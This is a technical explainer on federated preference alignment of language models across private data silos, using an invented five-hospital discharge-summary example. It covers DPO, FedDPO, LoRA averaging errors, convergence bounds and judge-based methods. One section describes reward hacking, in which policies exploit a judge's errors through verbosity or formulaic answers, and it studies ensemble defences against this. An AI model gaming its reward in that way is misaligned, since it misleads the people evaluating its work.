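# Federated preference-based alignment of language models across private data silos

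## What problem does federated preference alignment solve?

Federated preference alignment trains a language model on human judgements that several organisations hold but cannot share. It combines two older techniques. In preference-based alignment, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they chose. In federated learning, many data holders train one model together while each keeps its own records. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented one of the first working systems to combine the two.

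Suppose five hospitals use a language model to draft discharge summaries, which report a patient's diagnoses, test results, treatment and follow-up to whoever looks after the patient next. At each hospital, a clinician sees two drafts for the same patient and marks the better one. Each hospital wants a model that writes the drafts its clinicians would choose, but has fewer comparisons than it would like. None of the hospitals may let its records leave the building, so they cannot solve this by putting all five collections on one machine.

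The five-hospital example is invented, but its parts are real. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at a Dutch academic hospital in which eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The readable text stayed inside the hospital's systems, and clinicians there now routinely receive model drafts to edit. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026) describes a similar drafting tool for a trust of five London hospitals, built inside a secure data environment from only 52 admissions. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians in San Francisco were asked to choose outright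 between two one-sentence patient summaries. All three projects prompted an existing model and assessed what it wrote, but none trained a model on the judgements.

### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair has a prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer the judge preferred, all of which are sensitive for different reasons.

The prompt is nearly the patient's whole chart. In the Dutch study, the software assembled demographic data, the main problem, the problem list, coded clinical events and the clinical notes. Each note included its author, the author's role and the date, so the prompt exposes staff as well as patients. In San Francisco, the notes averaged 5,598 words per patient. The two answers are shorter but no safer, because a good summary keeps the most important information in the chart, and anyone who obtained only the answers would still learn the diagnosis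 and treatment.

A few thousand preference labels together reveal how an institution judges, even though each label is only a single bit. If a hospital's clinicians kept choosing drafts that did not mention delays in treatment, an outsider could find that pattern in the labels. A bank's labels on replies to refused loan applicants would let a competitor infer much about the bank's lending policy. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats both the inputs and the preferences as private, and data protection law may restrict sharing either.

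Removing names from hospital records before pooling them may not protect patients' privacy. The sequence of dates, diagnoses and procedures in a chart can identify a patient without a name, and a chart without those details is useless for judging a summary. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) note in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* that, in general, an "anonymised" dataset can still expose people once someone joins it with other data. Removing personal information works tolerably for simpler text, such as a request to write a short story. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) filtered it out of OpenAI customers' prompts before training on them.

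### Turning choices into scores

A label records only that one answer beat another. To train on it, one needs a quantity to push up, and most methods get it from a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between the two rewards:

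$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%.

We can invert the formula to convert a vote share $p$ into a gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 75% of clinicians prefer the first draft, the gap is $\log 3$, about 1.1. In the San Francisco study, the physicians chose the model's sentence 50 times and their colleague's 38 times, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, the model's share was 56.8%, which gives a gap of about 0.27. The 95% interval for the share runs from 46.4% to 66.7%, which corresponds to gaps from −0.14 to 0.69. So 88 choices are too few to establish which kind of summary these physicians prefer, which is only a small part of what a model has to learn.

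The model's predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of them. Because the model has a single score per answer, it also cannot distinguish inconsistent clinicians from clinicians who disagree with each other: a split of 75 to 25 looks the same whether every clinician would pick the first draft three times in four, or one clinician in four always picks the second and the rest always pick the first. Some inconsistency is normal. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, even though they had written the criteria themselves.

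### Training on the scores

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it has two stages once a starting model exists. First comes a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimise, over all the preference pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. This loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the other. Then the policy, the language model that is to be aligned, writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (typically one called PPO) shifts the policy towards higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

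$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Without this penalty, the policy starts to produce text unlike the reward model's training data, where high scores are unreliable.

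The method works well. In the Reddit experiment, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general instructions, using judgements from about 40 contractors, who preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Both experiments assumed that a single organisation owned the data. For the second, OpenAI collected the prompts through its own interface and hired the people who ranked the responses, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects that group's preferences.

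Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution. For a given reward, the ideal policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward answers:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

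$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

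$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. Each ratio measures how much likelier an answer has become since training began, and this serves as the answer's reward. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero, and the implied preference is an even 50%. To express the 75% preference from above with $\beta = 0.1$, training has to raise the odds of the chosen draft against the rejected one by a factor of $3^{10}$, about 59,000. That sounds violent, but spread over a draft of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) it comes to roughly 4% per token. The gradient also gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round; when Rafailov and colleagues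 removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO performed as well as or better than PPO at summarisation and dialogue, and was much simpler to run. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) has since applied DPO to clinical text. It forms preference pairs without a human judge, using a draft summary as the rejected answer and a revision with fewer invented facts as the chosen one.

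DPO has a practical advantage for the five hospitals because each one can compute the loss using only its own preference pairs, the current policy and the frozen reference model. In *FedPDPO*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) prefer DPO for federated work because it doesn't require combining reward models or generating new answers from the policy during training.

### Averaging in place of pooling

What remains is to get one policy out of five separate trainings. The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced for mobile phones. In the language of the field each hospital is a client, and a coordinator called the server runs the process without holding any records. One round goes like this:

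1. The server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to the clients.
2. Each client $k$ starts from $\theta_t$ and trains for a while on its own $n_k$ preference pairs, here with the DPO loss, arriving at its own parameters $\theta_{t+1}^k$.
3. Each client returns those parameters, and no text.
4. The server takes their mean, weighted by how much data each client has, and the next round begins from there.

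In symbols, with $n$ the total number of pairs,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_{t+1}^k$$

If three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 preference pairs, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the largest hospital has more weight than the other two combined.

If every client took one gradient step over all its data, the weighted mean would equal one step on the pooled data, and federation would change only where the computation happens. FedAvg lets clients take many steps between averages. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the 2016 experiments, but the result no longer exactly matches pooled training. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad model. McMahan and colleagues saw this with two models that read handwritten digits, trained from different random starting points. When the two models shared a starting point,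 their average did better on the full training set than either model alone. Step 1 ensures that all clients start each round from the same parameters.

Sending a whole language model back and forth would be slow, and training all of it expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, offer a way round both problems. Their method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

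$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has as many rows as $W_0$, $A$ has as many columns as $W_0$, and the dimension they share, the rank $r$, is small. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a size found in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while at rank 4 $B$ and $A$ have 98,304 in total. The set of such corrections is called a LoRA adapter. In the preference training of Ye and colleagues, the adapter for a model with 6.7 billion parameters had 4.2 million parameters, or 0.06% of the total, and the clients exchanged only the adapter.

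Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish cross-device training, where the clients are phones or sensors, from cross-silo training, where they are organisations such as hospitals. Cross-device training may involve as many as ten billion devices. Each will probably take part only once, and 5% or more drop out of a given round. Cross-silo training typically involves between 2 and 100 organisations. The server can identify each one, and they are nearly always available and can store information between rounds. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, also put the usual number within a hundred, and note that most research had focused on cross-device training. A hospital can also afford the hardware, since one data-centre graphics processor was enough for the preference training just described.

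The meaning of "federated" has changed. The 2019 definition required raw data to stay with the client. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) proposed a new definition based on privacy principles. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for phone keyboards that meets only the new definition. The phones upload encrypted training data, and all the training runs on sealed server hardware that the operator cannot look into. The hospitals in the running example follow the older pattern, keeping their records on site and sharing model parameters.

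### What the parties hope to gain, and what stands in the way

A hospital with a few hundred preference pairs will have almost none for rare diseases or small departments. Other hospitals' comparisons could fill these gaps, and the fair test is to compare the joint model with the local-only baseline, the model the hospital could have trained on its own data. Ye and colleagues ran this comparison for medical question answering, training on example answers instead of preferences. Averaged over nine benchmarks, a model trained on one client's data scored 0.398 and a FedAvg model trained across 20 clients scored 0.446. But when they joined four clients with different specialities, the joint model scored 0.805 on a finance test, below the 0.834 of the finance client's own model. Competitors also worry about what Kairouz and colleagues call the free-rider problem, where a party that contributes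 little receives the same model as everyone else.

The hospitals may also disagree about what makes a good summary. In the Dutch study, the model's summaries were less complete but more concise than the physicians', and their total scores were about the same. A hospital that prioritizes completeness and one that prioritizes brevity could therefore label the same pair in opposite ways without either making a mistake. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) used a language model to compare two systems' summaries, once for what they left out and once for what they added. The winner changed in 102 of the 135 admissions that had a clear winner on both criteria. This suggests that such disagreements could be common, though a human panel might switch less often.

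Preference conflict occurs when clients make opposite choices on the same pair of responses. Clients can also differ only in their inputs, as when a children's hospital and a cancer centre see different patients but would agree on any given pair. One shared model can in principle handle input differences, but Kairouz and colleagues suggest that preference conflict may make some personalisation essential, meaning a separate version of the model for each client. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues on software vulnerabilities, DPO's average accuracy fell from 87.2% when the clients' data were alike to 80.3% when they were not, though the comparison does not separate the two kinds of difference.

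Even when a hospital keeps its records on site, the parameters it returns are computed from its patients' charts, and part of the charts may be recoverable from them. In the paper that introduced FedAvg, McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a simple model that counts words, where the update reveals exactly which words a user typed. They thought the summed updates of a large neural network would be harder to attack, but noted that attacks were still possible.

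What a model learns at one hospital may also not apply at another. Early results from ordinary, pooled training were encouraging. Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit-trained model summarised news articles nearly as well as a model trained on news, and Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied none of the training data liked the resulting model about as much as those who had. But each test changed only the topic or the judges, while moving from a children's hospital to a cancer centre changes the patients, the vocabulary and the clinicians' habits all at once.

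## How do separate parties train one shared model on their own preferences?

The most direct method is to run federated averaging with the DPO loss, which Ye and colleagues proposed in February 2024 as FedDPO. They chose DPO over RLHF because RLHF's two stages are tedious to coordinate and its training is unstable. Instability is a bigger problem in federated training, where a failed run has to be restarted at several organisations at once.

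### One round of FedDPO

Before the first round, every hospital receives the same instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to follow requests from example answers. This reference model stays fixed for the whole run. Each hospital attaches a LoRA adapter to it and can recover the reference by switching the adapter off, so the hospital needs only one copy of the large weights.

A round follows the FedAvg steps, with the adapter in place of the full parameters. The server weights each hospital by its share of the pairs held by that round's participants. For its local training, a hospital computes the probability of both answers with the adapter on and off. This gives each pair a margin $h$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and the gradient of that loss is

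$$-\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big).$$

The factor $\sigma(-h)$ is one half for every pair at the start and approaches zero once the policy separates the two answers.

Every hospital has to use the same reference model. DPO pulls the policy's log-odds between two answers towards the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so two hospitals with identical labels but different reference models would pull the shared model towards different targets. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) call this reference drift in *Vision Paper*. FedDPO, as Ye and colleagues define it, prevents this drift by using a single reference model that never changes.

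Jiang and colleagues propose resetting every client's reference model to the current shared model every few rounds. They tested this on a 16-million-parameter model with no pretraining, using 120 preference pairs in total. The loss fell to about 0.62 with resets but stayed at 0.68 to 0.70 without any synchronisation, which is roughly where DPO starts, since a zero margin gives a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A version without a server, in which each client kept its first reference throughout, reached 0.55, but the figures are hard to compare because each reset returns the loss to 0.69 by construction. A moving reference also no longer ties the policy to the original model. On this evidence, there is little reason to replace the fixed reference.

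### The first results

Ye and colleagues tested FedDPO with five clients, two of which took part in each of 100 rounds. They started from a chat model that had no safety training. In each round, each participating client trained for ten steps, with 32 preference pairs per step, and uploaded an adapter of about 17 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter.

One training run used UltraFeedback, which has 62,000 prompts with answers scored by AI, and another used HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. MT-Bench rates a model's conversation out of ten. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and a keyword search counts how many the model refuses.

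| Training | MT-Bench, after UltraFeedback | Harmful requests refused, after HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.05 | 15.6% |
| Local-only | 4.35 | 31.4% |
| FedAvg | 4.52 | 39.0% |
| FedProx | 4.46 | 19.2% |
| SCAFFOLD | 4.16 | 44.8% |
| FedAvgM | 4.39 | 42.9% |

FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedAvgM are variants of FedAvg. FedProx penalises a client for moving away from the shared model, SCAFFOLD corrects each client's gradients towards the common direction, and FedAvgM adds momentum at the server. FedAvg beat the local-only baseline on both tests, but the variants' results were inconsistent. FedProx lost most of the gain in refusals, perhaps because its penalty slows learning, as Ye and colleagues suggest. SCAFFOLD refused harmful requests most often, but its conversation score was below the local model's. Ye and colleagues nevertheless state that every federated method beat local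 training on that data.

Part of FedAvg's lead may come from extra computation. The local model trained for 1,000 steps of 32 pairs, or 32,000 pairs in total. FedAvg had two clients training in every round, so it processed 64,000. On UltraFeedback, that was about one pass over all clients' data, while the local model went over its own 12,400 pairs about two and a half times. A local run with twice the batch size would have separated the effect of more data from the effect of more computation.

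The larger limitation is that Ye and colleagues split each dataset at random, so every client held a small sample of the same pool, with the same kinds of prompt and the same judges. This removes the hard part of the problem, because the clients' inputs don't differ and their preferences don't conflict. The experiment supports the narrower claim that averaging adapters recovers some of what pooling would give when clients are alike and each has too little data.

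### Averaging adapters is not averaging updates

FedDPO's averaging step also contains an error. The server averages the matrices $A$ and $B$ separately, but each client's learned change to the model's weights is their product, $BA$.

If the matrices have a single entry, one hospital might end a round with $B = A = 1$ and another with $B = A = -1$. Each product $BA$ is 1, so both hospitals have learned the same update, and the mean update is 1. But averaging the $B$s and $A$s separately gives 0 for each, so the server sends back an update of 0 and loses what both hospitals learned.

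With client weights $p_k$ and averages $\bar B$ and $\bar A$, the error is

$$\sum_k p_k B_k A_k - \bar B \bar A = \sum_k p_k\,(B_k - \bar B)(A_k - \bar A).$$

The error from averaging $B$ and $A$ separately is a covariance that measures whether clients that deviate in $B$ also deviate in $A$. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) describes this error as structural and identifies it as the reason this kind of averaging is fragile when clients' data differ. If five hospitals have equal weight, multiplying out $\bar B \bar A$ gives 25 products, and 20 of them combine one hospital's $B$ with another's $A$.

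The formula also implies that the error is small when clients train briefly on similar data. All clients start a round from the same two matrices, so after ten steps on such data both deviations are small and their product is even smaller. The error grows with longer local training and with data that differs more between clients, and *CFLoRA* (2026) adds that it compounds from round to round. The random split used by Ye and colleagues was therefore close to the mildest case.

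The server could multiply out each client's $BA$ and average the products. However, *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) explains that the clients train $A$ and $B$, and the averaged product does not in general factor back into matrices of that size. Its rank can be as high as the number of clients times the adapter's rank, so five adapters of rank 8 may need rank 40. *FedFit* (2026) notes that compressing the result back to rank 8 with a singular value decomposition takes a great deal of computation for large models and loses information.

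One group of fixes removes the error by keeping one factor the same at every client. If all hospitals share $A$, the mean of the products $B_kA$ is exactly $\bar B A$. The simplest version freezes $A$ permanently, which leaves the adapter less room to learn. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) has clients train the two matrices in turn, so that both can still change. *CFLoRA* uses a mask shared by all clients to select complementary parts of the two matrices, and *FedFit* combines phases that train only one matrix with phases that train both, followed by a correction.

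*FedEx-LoRA* (2024) corrects the error in the average. The server averages $A$ and $B$ as before, computes the error, and adds it to the frozen weights. In the example above, the adapter would be 0 and the frozen weight would rise by 1, which gives the right total. This method is exact, but the correction can have high rank, which makes it more data to send than an adapter. It would also complicate DPO, because once the frozen weights include a correction, switching off the adapter no longer gives the original reference model. Each hospital would have to store that model separately.

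*FraQ* (2026) computes a low-rank version of the exact average, with some loss, without building the full matrix. *FedRot-LoRA* (2026) rotates the clients' factors into alignment before averaging. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, because rotating $B$ one way and $A$ the opposite way leaves $BA$ unchanged. In the one-entry case, a rotation is a change of sign, which turns the second hospital's $-1$ and $-1$ into 1 and 1, so the average is correct.

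The choice also affects privacy. To average the products exactly, the server must see each hospital's $A$ and $B$ together, which rules out secure aggregation because it reveals only sums. If every hospital uses the same $A$ or the same $B$, the server needs only the sum of the other factor, which secure aggregation can provide.

### Does the training converge?

Even with exact averaging, several rounds of local training might pull the shared model back and forth without settling. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, gives a convergence bound for FedDPO. With $N$ clients all taking part in $R$ rounds of $E$ local steps at step size $\eta$, the squared gradient of the overall loss $\mathcal{L}$, averaged over the rounds, is at most

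$$\frac{2(\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^*)}{\eta E R} + \frac{2L\eta\zeta^2}{N} + 8L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2.$$

The first term depends on the gap between the starting loss and the best possible one, and it shrinks as training goes on. The second comes from the noise $\zeta^2$ of training on small batches, which averaging over more clients reduces. The third is the error caused by differences between clients, where $\kappa^2$ measures how far their gradients lie from their common mean and $L$ limits how sharply the gradient can change. Halving the step size cuts the third term to a quarter but doubles the first. At any fixed step size, the third term is a floor that neither more communication nor longer training will lower, as *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) points out.

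A gradient of zero means only that no small change to the shared model would improve the average loss, so a hospital may still be worse off with the shared model than with its own. The constants in the bound also assume a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, which is not true of a transformer. Jiang leaves the behaviour of LoRA adapters to future work.

The accompanying experiments used a model with 82 million parameters and five clients with 120 pairs each. The remaining gap fell from about 0.87 with one local step per round to about 0.10 with three and 0.04 with six. Jiang notes that the term for client differences was negligible at the step size of 0.0001, so this experiment is a weak test of that term. The gap also fell as more clients took part in each round, from about 0.56 with one client to about 0.29 with three and 0.10 with all five. Training on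 pooled data converged more slowly than FedDPO, but it used a smaller effective batch, so this result doesn't establish the best that pooling could achieve.

### Reinforcement learning at each client

DPO learns from a fixed set of old comparisons. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, let each client judge what the current model produces. Client $k$ trains on the reward

$$R_k = R_k^0 + \lambda H_k,$$

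where $R_k^0$ is a reward from the task itself, $H_k$ is that client's human feedback, and $\lambda$ sets how much the feedback counts. In each round the client samples outputs from the policy, collects feedback on them, and takes several policy-gradient steps, which make highly rewarded outputs likelier. It then sends the change in its parameters, and the server adds the plain mean of these changes to the shared model. The feedback stays at the client. The practical cost is that someone, or a locally trained reward model, has to keep supplying feedback while training runs. FedDPO can reuse comparisons that a hospital collected months ago.

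Fan and colleagues present the method as having guaranteed convergence. They assume smooth and bounded gradients, bounded noise, and feedback no larger than $H_{\max}$. They also assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which any policy with a zero gradient is the best possible policy, so training cannot get stuck at a mediocre one. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning. From these they derive a guarantee for a single round. In the symbols used above, with $J$ the average expected reward and $G$ the bound on the gradients,

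$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})] \ge J(\theta_t) + \eta E\Big(1 - \frac{L\eta E}{2}\Big)\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|^2 - \frac{L\eta^2E^2}{2N}(G^2 + \zeta^2) - \lambda H_{\max}.$$

The last term is odd because it remains even when the step size is zero. The model and its reward then stay the same, yet the inequality still allows for a loss of $\lambda H_{\max}$, so the bound is true but useless at that point. The gain in the second term is at most $\|\nabla J\|^2/2L$ for any step size, so the bound guarantees progress only while the squared gradient norm exceeds $2L\lambda H_{\max}$. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a good policy, and the bound then stops guaranteeing progress. The final theorem has the same problem. Its bound on the distance from the best policy includes $\frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{\max}$, where $\mu$ is the constant in the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, and adding rounds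 or clients does not reduce this term.

The term seems to be unnecessary. In their appendix, Fan and colleagues subtract it at the end of the derivation as a "worst-case adjustment" for human feedback, but $J$ already includes the feedback. For one local step per round, the standard argument gives a guarantee without it:

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})] \ge J(\theta_t) + \eta\Big(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla J(\theta_t)\|^2 - \frac{L\eta^2\zeta^2}{2N}.$$

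The proof has a more serious gap when clients take several local steps. It must bound the error from clients drifting apart during a round, but it drops part of that bound by assuming the learning rate is small. The theorem then sets $\eta E = 1/L$, where the full bound is at least as large as the gain from the round. The claimed convergence rate therefore does not follow from the proof. The method may well converge in practice, but so far the evidence for that is empirical.

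The experimental evidence is modest. In the first experiment, the clients were ten users of the film-rating site MovieLens, and the task was to predict whether a user would give a film four stars or more. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7% over five rounds. How well the model ranked films varied widely between users, with rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.61. The clients used Q-learning, whereas the theory covers policy gradients.

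The second experiment came closer to language-model alignment. Five clients, each with about 10,000 IMDb film reviews, trained GPT-2 to write reviews with a given sentiment. In a single run, the average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in five rounds and overtook that of centralised training after roughly 1,500 samples. The feedback came from a set of rules for MovieLens and a sentiment classifier for IMDb, not from people. The weight that IMDb clients put on sentiment against fluency ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, but no two clients wanted opposite things.

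### Learning from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down

FedDPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but in routine work a clinician usually sees one draft and either keeps or discards it. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from these single judgements. Like DPO, it measures how much more likely an answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model. It compares that measure with a baseline for how far the trained model has moved from the reference overall, then pushes good answers above the baseline and bad ones below it.

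Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared KTO with DPO on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model. Their data were real chatbot conversations grouped by user, which gives more natural clients than a random split. They split each preference pair into one good and one bad example so that KTO could train on the same data. They ran both methods with seven ways of combining the clients' updates and scored the results on three benchmarks. KTO did better than DPO in all 21 comparisons. With FedAvg, KTO scored 8.14 on the first turn of MT-Bench and DPO scored 7.84. KTO refused 15.8% of harmful requests, compared with 12.5% for DPO and 9.6% for the original model, so neither method made the model safe.

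The 21 comparisons are far from independent, because they all use the same dataset and base model, and two of the three benchmarks use the same judge, a 13-billion-parameter language model. The results table also lacks a local-only baseline.

In a further test, Spadea and Seneviratne assigned the good and bad answers to clients at random, so one client might hold the good answer to a prompt and another the bad one. DPO cannot train on such data. KTO still beat the earlier DPO results in 20 of 21 cases. They interpret this as resilience to differences between clients, but shuffling everyone's data makes the clients more alike. The test does show that KTO does not need the same client to hold both answers.

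Labels on single answers depend on how strict the judge is, whereas in a comparison strictness affects both answers equally and cancels out. Suppose one hospital's clinicians accept 80% of drafts and another's accept 30%, even though they would agree on the better draft in every pair. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels would contradict each other on many drafts, and joint training would treat a difference in strictness as a difference in preferences. The hospitals would have to agree on what counts as acceptable before combining such labels.

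## Can the parties share a judge instead of the model?

FedDPO and FedRLHF both send the policy back and forth, so every hospital has to train a copy of the large model. The alternative is to first learn the hospitals' preferences in a separate, often smaller model, the judge, and then align the policy on the server. This brings back the two stages of RLHF that FedDPO avoids, but the hospitals share only the judge or its scores, and none of them has to train the large model.

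### One selector for all clients

Wu and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, FedBis, in July 2024. Its judge is a binary selector, a language model that reads a prompt with two answers and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one. An ordinary reward model processes the prompt separately with each answer, and training has to keep both computations in memory to compare the scores. The selector reads the prompt once, followed by both answers, which saves the most memory when the prompt is long, such as a patient's chart.

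FedBis has four steps:

1. Each client turns its preference pairs into a classification task. Every pair appears twice, once in each order, so the selector gains nothing by always choosing the first answer.
2. The clients train the selector with FedAvg, exchanging only its LoRA adapter.
3. The server generates several answers to each of its own prompts with the policy, and the selector labels every pair. Four answers to a prompt give six pairs.
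4. The server trains the policy on the labelled pairs with DPO.

The clients' work ends after step 2. Their prompts, answers and labels stay on their own systems, and secure aggregation can hide each client's selector update from the server.

Step 3 is the difficult one because the server needs suitable prompts. For discharge summaries, these would be patient charts, which the hospitals cannot share. One hospital could run the server on its own charts, or the parties could generate synthetic ones.

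### Reward hacking and a panel of selectors

Every trained judge makes errors, and a policy trained against the judge can learn to exploit them, raising its score without improving its answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) call this reward hacking in *Helping or Herding?*. In their experiments, models trained for summary quality became too verbose, models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the effect of the judge's errors grows exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the reference model weakens.

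FedBis gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors than PPO does. Under PPO, the policy keeps generating new answers and can drift towards whatever the judge overrates. In FedBis, the judge labels a fixed set of answers from the starting model, although DPO training on those labels can still exaggerate a feature they wrongly favour, such as length.

Wu and colleagues' extension, FedBiscuit, uses several selectors, three or five in the tests. During a warm-up, the server trains each selector in turn for 50 rounds on randomly drawn clients, so that the selectors differ. It then sends every client all the selectors. Each client measures each selector's loss on held-out preference pairs and joins the group of the selector with the lowest loss. If a group is too large, the server moves the surplus clients to selectors that suit them less well, until the group sizes differ by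 at most one. Each group then trains its own selector, and the grouping repeats every 50 or 100 rounds. When the server labels its answer pairs, the selectors vote, and using an odd number of them prevents ties.

The hope is that an answer that fools one selector will not fool most of them. Balancing the groups ensures that no selector goes untrained or serves only a handful of clients, but the groups may not match real differences of opinion. With 53 clients and three selectors, the smallest group has 17 members, so eight clients with unusual preferences would have to share their selector with at least nine others.

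Voting helps only if the selectors make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of five reward models resisted reward hacking better than single models, and that groups whose members were pretrained separately did better than groups whose members differed only in fine-tuning. FedBiscuit's selectors are adapters on one pretrained model, so they resemble the weaker groups, but they learn from different clients, whereas the fine-tuned models in that study all learned from the same data.

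Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show what shared mistakes cost. If $J$ judges have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error of their mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, three judges reduce the variance to 67% of a single judge's and five reduce it to 60%, but adding more judges never brings it below 50%. The formula applies to averaged scores, but voting has the same weakness, because judges who share a mistake all vote the same wrong way. Afrin and Shihab also prove that such a mistake cannot be detected from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates long summaries equally, the scores look just as they would if long summaries really were better. Finding the error requires an outside check, such as a clinician's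 review.

### The tests on summaries and questions

For summarisation, Wu and colleagues used the human comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues, and made each of the 53 annotators a client. Each client had between 1 and 12,985 comparisons. The server held about 42,800 other posts without labels. A language model called Auto-J then compared the policy's summaries of 6,553 new posts with human-written ones. The table gives the share of these comparisons that the policy won. The last three rows use a selector with 0.5 billion parameters.

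| Training | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| FedDPO | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| FedBis | 86.7% | 89.6% |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| FedBiscuit, five selectors | 74.0% | 82.0% |

FedBis improved both policies by a wide margin. FedDPO made Gemma-2B much worse but barely changed LLaMA-2-7B, which had 5,032 wins before training and 5,047 after. Wu and colleagues overlook the LLaMA-2-7B result when they write that all baselines lost at least 20% compared with the untrained model.

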